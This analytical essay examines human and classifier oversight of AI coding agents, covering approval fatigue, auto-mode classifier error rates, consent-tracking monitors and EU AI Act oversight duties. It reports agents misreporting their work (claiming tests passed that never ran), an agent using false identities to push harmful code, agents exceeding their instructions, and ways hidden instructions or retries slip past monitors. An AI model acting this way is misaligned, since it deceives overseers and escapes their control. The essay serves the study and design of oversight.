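In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and cited it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so users who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. The approval rate therefore can't show that users approve by reflex, though many may well do so.

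Suppose a developer answers 10,000 prompts, of which 20 are dangerous. The table compares three imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only what is dangerous | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% |
| Also refuses commands that seem unnecessary | 20 | 280 | 97% | 0% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 0.6 on average | 299.4 on average | 97% | 97% |

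The first reviewer never makes a mistake and still approves more often than real users do. The other two have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and the other stops almost none.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task. This suggests that people read the plans, but a plan can be wrong in many ways unrelated to danger, so a higher rejection rate than for permission prompts is expected.

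The settings people choose seem more informative. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. This decline in scrutiny when people face many mostly harmless requests is called approval fatigue.

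New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to supervising the work as a whole.

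### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure people's miss rate, Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the text had changed.

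The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The classifier, the model that now makes these decisions, blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were stopped only by the classifier and 6 only by the testers. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
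| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the user or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and the user would have to answer every prompt to achieve it.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in the sessions but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop of 12 percentage points is similar to the drops in the vigilance experiments, but participants in those experiments started out detecting most of the signals.

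Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and about 870 would still have got through. Sending fewer prompts would therefore help, but not nearly enough. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh, which is much too optimistic, at least for people like these testers.

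The size of the decline is a little uncertain because each tester answered only one dangerous prompt, so the figures being compared come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show that prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

### Were the misses independent?

A person and a monitor may miss the same cases, as noted in the opening section. Here, people caught 6 (5%) of the classifier's 116 misses. If people and the classifier made errors independently, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the 1,053 cases are independent of each other.

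That condition may not hold. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a handful, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two commands that look harmless to both people and software. We could then conclude little from the study about dangerous commands in general.

The dependence makes little difference to the combined miss rate. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the errors were independent, gives 0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5%, and the actual rate is 110 / 1,053 = 10.4%. A reviewer who misses 86.4% can't add much protection even if their errors are independent.

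The study also doesn't measure h, the share of alerts on which a person acts effectively. People refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but they saw an ordinary prompt without any warning. The study didn't test prompts with warnings, but a developer would probably refuse far more often if told that a safety check had flagged a command because it would delete a production database.

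The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Someone working on their own project has something to lose, and may recognise the name of the folder that holds the only copy of a client's data. On the other hand, people may take more care than usual when they are being evaluated. Owners probably do better than 13.6% on commands that threaten something they recognise, but how much better is unknown.

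Finally, the study gives no false-alarm rate for either side. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic released the mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most plans in August. Current versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, gives the order of the checks, and the March article explains the classifier's two stages.

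1. The user's own rules come first. They can block an action, force a prompt or allow something specific, such as running the project's tests. Auto mode sets aside rules that allow almost anything, such as "any Python command", because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a further check, apart from certain protected files. Developers can usually review and reverse such edits with version control.
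3. Everything else goes to a fast filter. The classifier answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers the same input again, this time reasoning step by step. This second verdict is final.
5. After a block, Claude receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

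In March, the software ended a run that reached either limit if no user was present to make the decision. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls, such as the text of a web page. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. Removing the results keeps an attacker's hidden instructions away from the classifier. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they seem to contain an attempt to hijack it.

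However, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up, because the results are hidden.

Anthropic tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching a set of real dangerous actions. When given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

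The user's messages therefore also serve as approval events, and the classifier has to judge what each one covers. Under the current rules, approval for a force-push (overwriting the shared history of a project) must name the specific branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. An approval also normally covers only one action. This is stricter than the folder rule in the section on approvals, which let the agent reuse an approval.

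If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier rereads the conversation for every check, and the ban is lost if the message disappears, which can happen when Claude Code condenses the conversation in a long session. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends blocking the action with a written rule, which doesn't depend on the conversation.

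### Error rates by stage

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data.

| | False-alarm rate, real tool calls | Miss rate, real dangerous actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
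| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most of the false alarms but also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. Whether that's a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the filter alone raises about 850 false alarms per 10,000 actions and misses 0.7 dangerous actions on average. Adding the reasoning stage reduces false alarms to 40 and increases misses to 1.7, so the share of blocked actions that are dangerous rises from about 1% to 17%.

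The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for safety, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused them or because a later check flagged them. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Determining what the user had approved was also the difficult part for the monitors that read approvals from a log.

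Retries add to the risk. Suppose that Claude responds to each block with another dangerous command, and that each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.83³ = 43%. The actual chance is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one version of a command is likely to block the next. The limit of three keeps the risk from growing further. It rarely interrupts harmless work, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% a session would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks.

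### Anthropic's evidence about its own product

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without stopping. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, took part in some of the testing by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement probably didn't come only from fitting the known ones.

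Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attacks with hidden instructions ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded with the permission checks off, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. The classifier had almost nothing to stop, so the result isn't strong evidence that it works.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and people who work on sensitive systems may well prefer manual approval. The safety systems could also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

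*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, particularly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through. He would also like more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious package when installing it looks like a normal step before running tests.

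Anthropic doesn't present the classifier as a full replacement for people. In March it said auto mode was not a suitable substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves. This advice relies on the assumption that people review a few important changes much better than the testers reviewed a stream of prompts. That's plausible, but the tester study provides no evidence for it.

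### Reviewers of agent-written code

Code review is a slower kind of approval. A programmer or an agent proposes a finished change, called a pull request, and a person reads it before it becomes part of the project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and less than 2% of the reviews concerned Claude Code.

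The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Most of the other reviews contained only comments, so they weren't rejections. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

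They checked several other explanations:

- Calendar time: in a separate model for each reviewer, approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done, while the date made little difference.
- Size: the pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work.
- General leniency: in the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose.

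The main rival explanation is that the agents' code got better. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule this out, because if only the agents improved, approval should rise for the agents alone, which is what happened. Better code would also need fewer comments.

The calendar check is a stronger argument against this explanation, because an improvement in the code should show up when reviews are compared by date. But a person's tenth review always comes later than their first, so experience and date are hard to separate within seven months. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best fit but don't claim to have proved it. Testing it would require counting the defects each reviewer let through in early and late reviews.

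Human review can stop an attack, even one aimed at the reviewer. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how a human maintainer noticed the problem and refused the change. AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. However, the maintainer was reviewing an unsolicited contribution, which invites more suspicion than the fiftieth permission prompt from one's own assistant.

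### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 97 of them about Claude Code. Confirmed harm was described in 158 of the reports, and demonstrated attacks or weaknesses in the rest. Among the cases where the reports showed whether users could recover from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which the system interpreted as the user's home folder.

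User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31, a prompt appeared but didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. Some reports fall into both groups. These counts can't show whether running with prompts is safer than running without them, because nobody knows how many sessions ran each way. Claude Code's large share of the reports may likewise reflect only its popularity. People are also more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a small mistake.

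The failure in the 31 cases arises because a prompt shows the text of a command, which may reveal very little about its effects. Approving "python3 setup.py", for instance, means approving whatever that script contains. A routine build command can run code from a malicious package that reads the user's passwords. Even someone who studies every prompt would approve commands like these, so the failure has nothing to do with fatigue.

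Zhong and colleagues therefore propose asking later, when the effects are known. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed the result. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject it. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions for the user. But a leaked password can't be taken back, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens a sensitive file, and its prompt names the file, not just the command.

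## An experiment on what the approver is shown

YoloFS names the sensitive file that an agent wants to open, but a file's name doesn't reveal where its contents came from. In one example, a user has an agent reconcile invoices from suppliers and allows it to send only the totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but approving it would break the user's restriction to totals.

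The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), who designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for such cases. They call the invoice case a cumulative violation because an approver can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A transfer to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, visible in the request itself. The time-window rule for deleting folders would not catch the invoice case either, because a recent approval that named report.csv would satisfy that rule. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when an approval prompt gives people too little information or control to supervise the agent.

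### Tracking where a file came from

The ledger's monitor records every tool call the agent makes, with its actual arguments and effects. When the agent writes a file, the monitor gives that file the origins of everything that went into it:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k).

So the new file inherits every origin of every input. If the agent renames report.csv or packs it into an archive, the raw invoices are still among its origins. The rule is cautious because it counts an input even if none of its content ended up in the file.

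Origins alone don't settle the invoice case, since a file of legitimate totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent derived the file, for example by adding up rows or by copying them. Before an action with outside consequences, it predicts the effect, compares it with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts:

- unknown, if the record of the relevant files is incomplete;
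- violation, if the record is complete and the effect would break the policy;
- allowed, in all other cases.

"Unknown" differs from "undecided" in the opening section, because what is missing is part of the past, and waiting will not supply it.

### From the record to a statement

The approval screen shows the user's restriction word for word and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement directly above the buttons says that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind this statement. The action isn't labeled a violation, so the approver still has to compare its effect with the restriction.

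The monitor never relies on the agent's own account of its work, because such accounts can omit actions and include unsupported claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions and found that a report covers about one action in eleven. Brevity explains much of the gap, because a typical session has 59 actions and its report contains four claims. Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run any. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

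### Four interfaces and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's restriction and a complete log in time order. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's restriction.

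| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points, of which supplying the evidence accounts for 22.5. The remaining 8.3 points are the difference between the log and the ledger, which isolates the effect of organising the evidence. After adjustment for the type of task and similar factors, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Organising the evidence probably helps, but this study is too small to establish it. The ledger also saved about five seconds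 per decision compared with the log, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Both were much more work than the conventional prompt.

People who saw more evidence also refused more legitimate requests, so part of the improvement may be due to caution. The signal detection model from the section on Uber's test crash gives a rough estimate of how much. If users of the conventional prompt had been as cautious as the ledger's users, refusing 14.2% of legitimate requests, but no better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests. By this estimate, caution explains about two-fifths of the fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%, and better judgement explains the rest.

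The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Log users approved 7 of 30 such requests, and so did ledger users. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed when the data has passed through several intermediate files.

The absolute figures are probably better than they would be in practice, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare. In Anthropic's study, each tester saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones, and 86% of testers approved it.

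### When people understand the action and approve it anyway

Describing an agent's actions clearly doesn't ensure that people keep it to its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action, each described in plain language, still approved these seven 40% of the time. The approval rate ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since someone may decide on the spot that they want the call.

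Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Their rules and answers blocked about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on each action individually. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, but it does cast doubt on the idea that a restriction in the user's own words is enough. The ledger quotes such a restriction back to the approver, who can still change their mind.

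### The monitor without a person

The volunteers judged prepared scenarios with correct statements. To test whether the monitor could find the violations itself, Hossain and colleagues ran it on 120 violating and 120 legitimate requests they had scripted from 24 pairs of templates. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On the legitimate requests, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

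Detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 60% without the links between files. Without the user's own policy, detection fell to 38% and false alerts tripled. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for the specific restriction.

In a separate test, two small open-weight language models worked as agents on tasks that contained attacks. When the system approved everything, the first agent carried out a forbidden effect in 43.3% of 120 runs and the second in 48.3%. When the monitor blocked every "violation" and "unknown", these rates fell to 5.0% and 5.8%, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. This drop was much larger when part of the event record was missing, because the monitor then returned "unknown" more often, and the first agent completed only 77% of its legitimate runs.

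### A rough estimate with a person deciding

How many unsafe requests would get through if the monitor only wrote the statement and a person made the final decision? An estimate needs several assumptions:

- The monitor detects 89.2% of unsafe requests, as it did in the scripted test.
- For these, the approver sees a correct statement and approves 24.2%, as the ledger's users did.
- For the other 10.8%, including the unknowns, the statement leaves out the problem. The approver then does as well as with a conventional prompt and approves 55%.
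- The approver doesn't tire, and unsafe requests are as common as in the study.

In the combined miss rate from the opening section, this means d = 0.892, h = 0.758 and u = 0.45. The share that gets through is

0.108 × 0.55 + 0.892 × 0.242 = 0.059 + 0.216 = 27.5%.

If the monitor blocked every "violation" and "unknown", only the seven requests it missed out of 120 (5.8%) would get through. Leaving the decision to a person lets through almost five times as many, and the monitor had labelled nearly four-fifths of those as violations.

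This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different test sets. The 89.2% comes from scripted requests, and the 24.2% comes from 20 volunteers and a separate set of scenarios. Requests that the monitor misses may also be unusually hard for people. The 5.0% from the agent test doesn't belong in the calculation because it is a share of all attacked runs, and in more than half of those the agent never proposed anything forbidden.

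The gap is still wide enough to support Hossain and colleagues' suggestion that the monitor should block what it can decide and send people only the unknown cases, with the missing evidence stated. If people approved 55% of the six unknowns, 8.6% of unsafe requests would get through. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points in a similar direction. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary of its results, the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions reached users more than it affected how well users corrected them.

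### Faster checking and false confidence

The volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect for an earlier interface, used with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. That interface listed each task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, and linked each mark to the relevant step.

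Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They were right in 35 of 48 cases with the standard display and 37 of 48 with the new one. With the new display, they rejected wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The sample is tiny, but the design of the new display could explain the higher confidence. Its check marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark.

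A passing automated test can have a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people code from an agent, some of which had defects that the provided checks missed. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, and in 79% of the failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who succeeded spent almost twice as long on the task, though some of that time presumably went into the repair.

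### Attention follows the agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested human supervision of an agent that operates websites. They used 16 kinds of dark patterns (designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box). Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent on the other half. Avoidance was higher under supervision than when people did the tasks themselves for ten patterns, equal for four and lower for two.

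The supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. Several noticed nothing about products the agent had not selected. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. The ledger's statement would spare people some of this work, but it might narrow their attention in the same way.

It is hard to tell from the comparison how much the supervisors contributed, because Operator was good at avoiding manipulation by itself. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With supervisors, avoidance rates were above 90% for the 11 and between 25% and 82% for the five. Operator was probably right to ask about those five, but they were also the patterns that people handled worst when working alone.

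### When to ask

With the ledger, the check comes only when the agent is about to act on the outside world. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when earlier checks are worthwhile. In its model, the agent gets each step right with some probability, and one error spoils every later step. At 90% per step, only 35% of ten-step tasks end correctly. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to choose the checkpoints that minimise the expected time spent confirming, finding errors and redoing work.

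Forty-eight people tried these checkpoints with simulated agents. They finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but the extra checks made the task slightly longer when it came late.

The model assumes the person's check is always right. Once a user confirms a step, the algorithm treats everything before it as correct, so a mistaken confirmation excludes the error from later searches. In the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also counts only time, but some actions, such as sending confidential invoices, cannot be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

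An earlier check might help with the multi-step violations where the ledger failed. A prompt shown when the agent copies the raw rows would need to explain only one step. But copying them is harmless if they never leave the company, so many such prompts would be unnecessary.

### Checking the monitor with its own summary

An approver who reads the full log can, in principle, notice a connection the monitor missed. The ledger's user gets a finished statement and has less reason to read the log, which raises the risk of automation bias. The links to recorded events let the user verify the statement's claims but not find what it omits. If the monitor loses the connection between report.csv and the raw rows, the statement may describe only a new file going to an approved auditor, and the linked events will all match that description. If the recorder never captured the copying, the full log won't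 show it either.

This dependence lowers u, the term in the combined miss rate for the share of the monitor's misses that the person catches. In the estimate above, reducing u from 45% to zero raises the share of unsafe requests that get through from 28% to 32%. The increase is small because the monitor misses so little. When part of the event record was missing, the monitor detected only 64% of cumulative violations. At that detection rate, the same calculation gives a share of 35% if people still catch 45% of the misses, and 52% if they catch none. The "unknown" verdict matters most when records are missing, because seeing that there is a gap gives the approver a reason to look elsewhere or refuse.

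Hossain and colleagues identify an experiment that no one has yet run, in which some summaries are deliberately wrong or incomplete. If a second group saw only the chronological log for the same requests, the experiment would measure how many errors people overlook because they have a summary. For now, the closest evidence is the study with the check marks, in which people accepted the agent's wrong answers with more confidence.

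## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The designers in the earlier sections chose to rely on a person, but EU law will soon require human oversight for many AI systems. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires it for systems classed as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or identify people from a distance by their faces.

### What providers and deployers must do

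The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must enable the overseers to:

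- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum for how well an overseer must perform. A provider could arguably meet the second requirement with a clear warning about automation bias, although knowing about the bias doesn't reliably protect people from it.

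Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months.

### When the duties begin

Neither set of duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the text of either article.

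| Systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use a 2027 hiring system for years without these oversight duties.

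The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support this knowledge, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter competence requirement, but it applies only to people who oversee high-risk systems.

The two articles would not directly govern most of the systems in the earlier sections. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws. A coding agent such as Claude Code isn't high-risk unless someone uses it for a listed purpose.

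### What a log can prove

A runtime monitor could supply evidence for several of these duties, but only about events that the system records.

| Duty | What the log can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits, notice anomalies | The system displayed a warning and the overseer opened it | The overseer understood the warning |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How often the overseer disagreed with the system | Whether they checked before agreeing |
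| Interpret the output | Which explanation was on the screen | Whether they read it correctly |
| Override the output | An override changed the final decision | Whether they noticed every case that needed one |
| Stop the system | It reached a safe state within two seconds of the command | Whether they would give the command in time |
| Competence, training, authority, support | A person with a training certificate was on duty | Whether the training was enough, or whether managers accept a costly stop |

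The stop control is the easiest to check, because a monitor can detect every violation of a rule that has a deadline. The deployer would still need to run drills, since the monitor collects no evidence about the control unless someone uses it.

The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris shows that an alert can reach a person without leading to prompt action. The fire didn't involve AI, but Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use it to illustrate failures of human involvement. The alarm system detected the fire and sent a message to an employee on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who didn't answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. A log would show that the alert arrived, even though the employee lacked the training,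 support and perhaps the authority to act on it.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a European Commission forum post promoting an open-source monitoring tool, argues that companies should record a decision for every consequential action an AI agent takes. An agent may read, export and then delete data, and each step may look harmless. The post treats such records as evidence for an assessment, not proof of compliance. One reply objects that a company should first justify giving the agent all three permissions, which a record of its actions cannot do.

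*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests measuring how well overseers detect problems and intervene, how long this takes, how demanding it is, and whether the system recovers. It also points out that a request for approval after an irreversible action is only a notification. A monitor can check whether the request came before the action, but measuring how well overseers detect problems requires testing them.

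In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss options for such tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A modest experiment would be to plant known errors among the overseer's normal cases. An overseer who misses 10% of errors would catch 29 planted errors in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). Catching all 29 is therefore fairly good evidence of a miss rate below 10%, at least for errors of that kind.

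### The two-person rule

Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two members of staff must confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away.

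The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 still prohibits the police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a biometric search of recorded material.

A monitor can check the rule with the logic from the section on approvals. For every match m,

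□ ∀m (act(m) → ∃p ∃q (p ≠ q ∧ ⧫ confirm(p, m) ∧ ⧫ confirm(q, m))).

In words, nobody acts on a match unless two different people have confirmed it. The formula doesn't capture "separately", so a trace satisfies it even if the second person sees the first one's answer before clicking "confirm".

The value of the second check depends on how often the second person makes the same mistake as the first. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, NUREG/CR-1278, gives a simple way to estimate this, in which the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two people's errors. Let p be each checker's miss rate, here the share of false matches they wrongly confirm. The table gives the second checker's miss rate on cases the first has missed, and the joint miss rate when p is 10%.

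| Dependence | Formula for the second checker | Second checker's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

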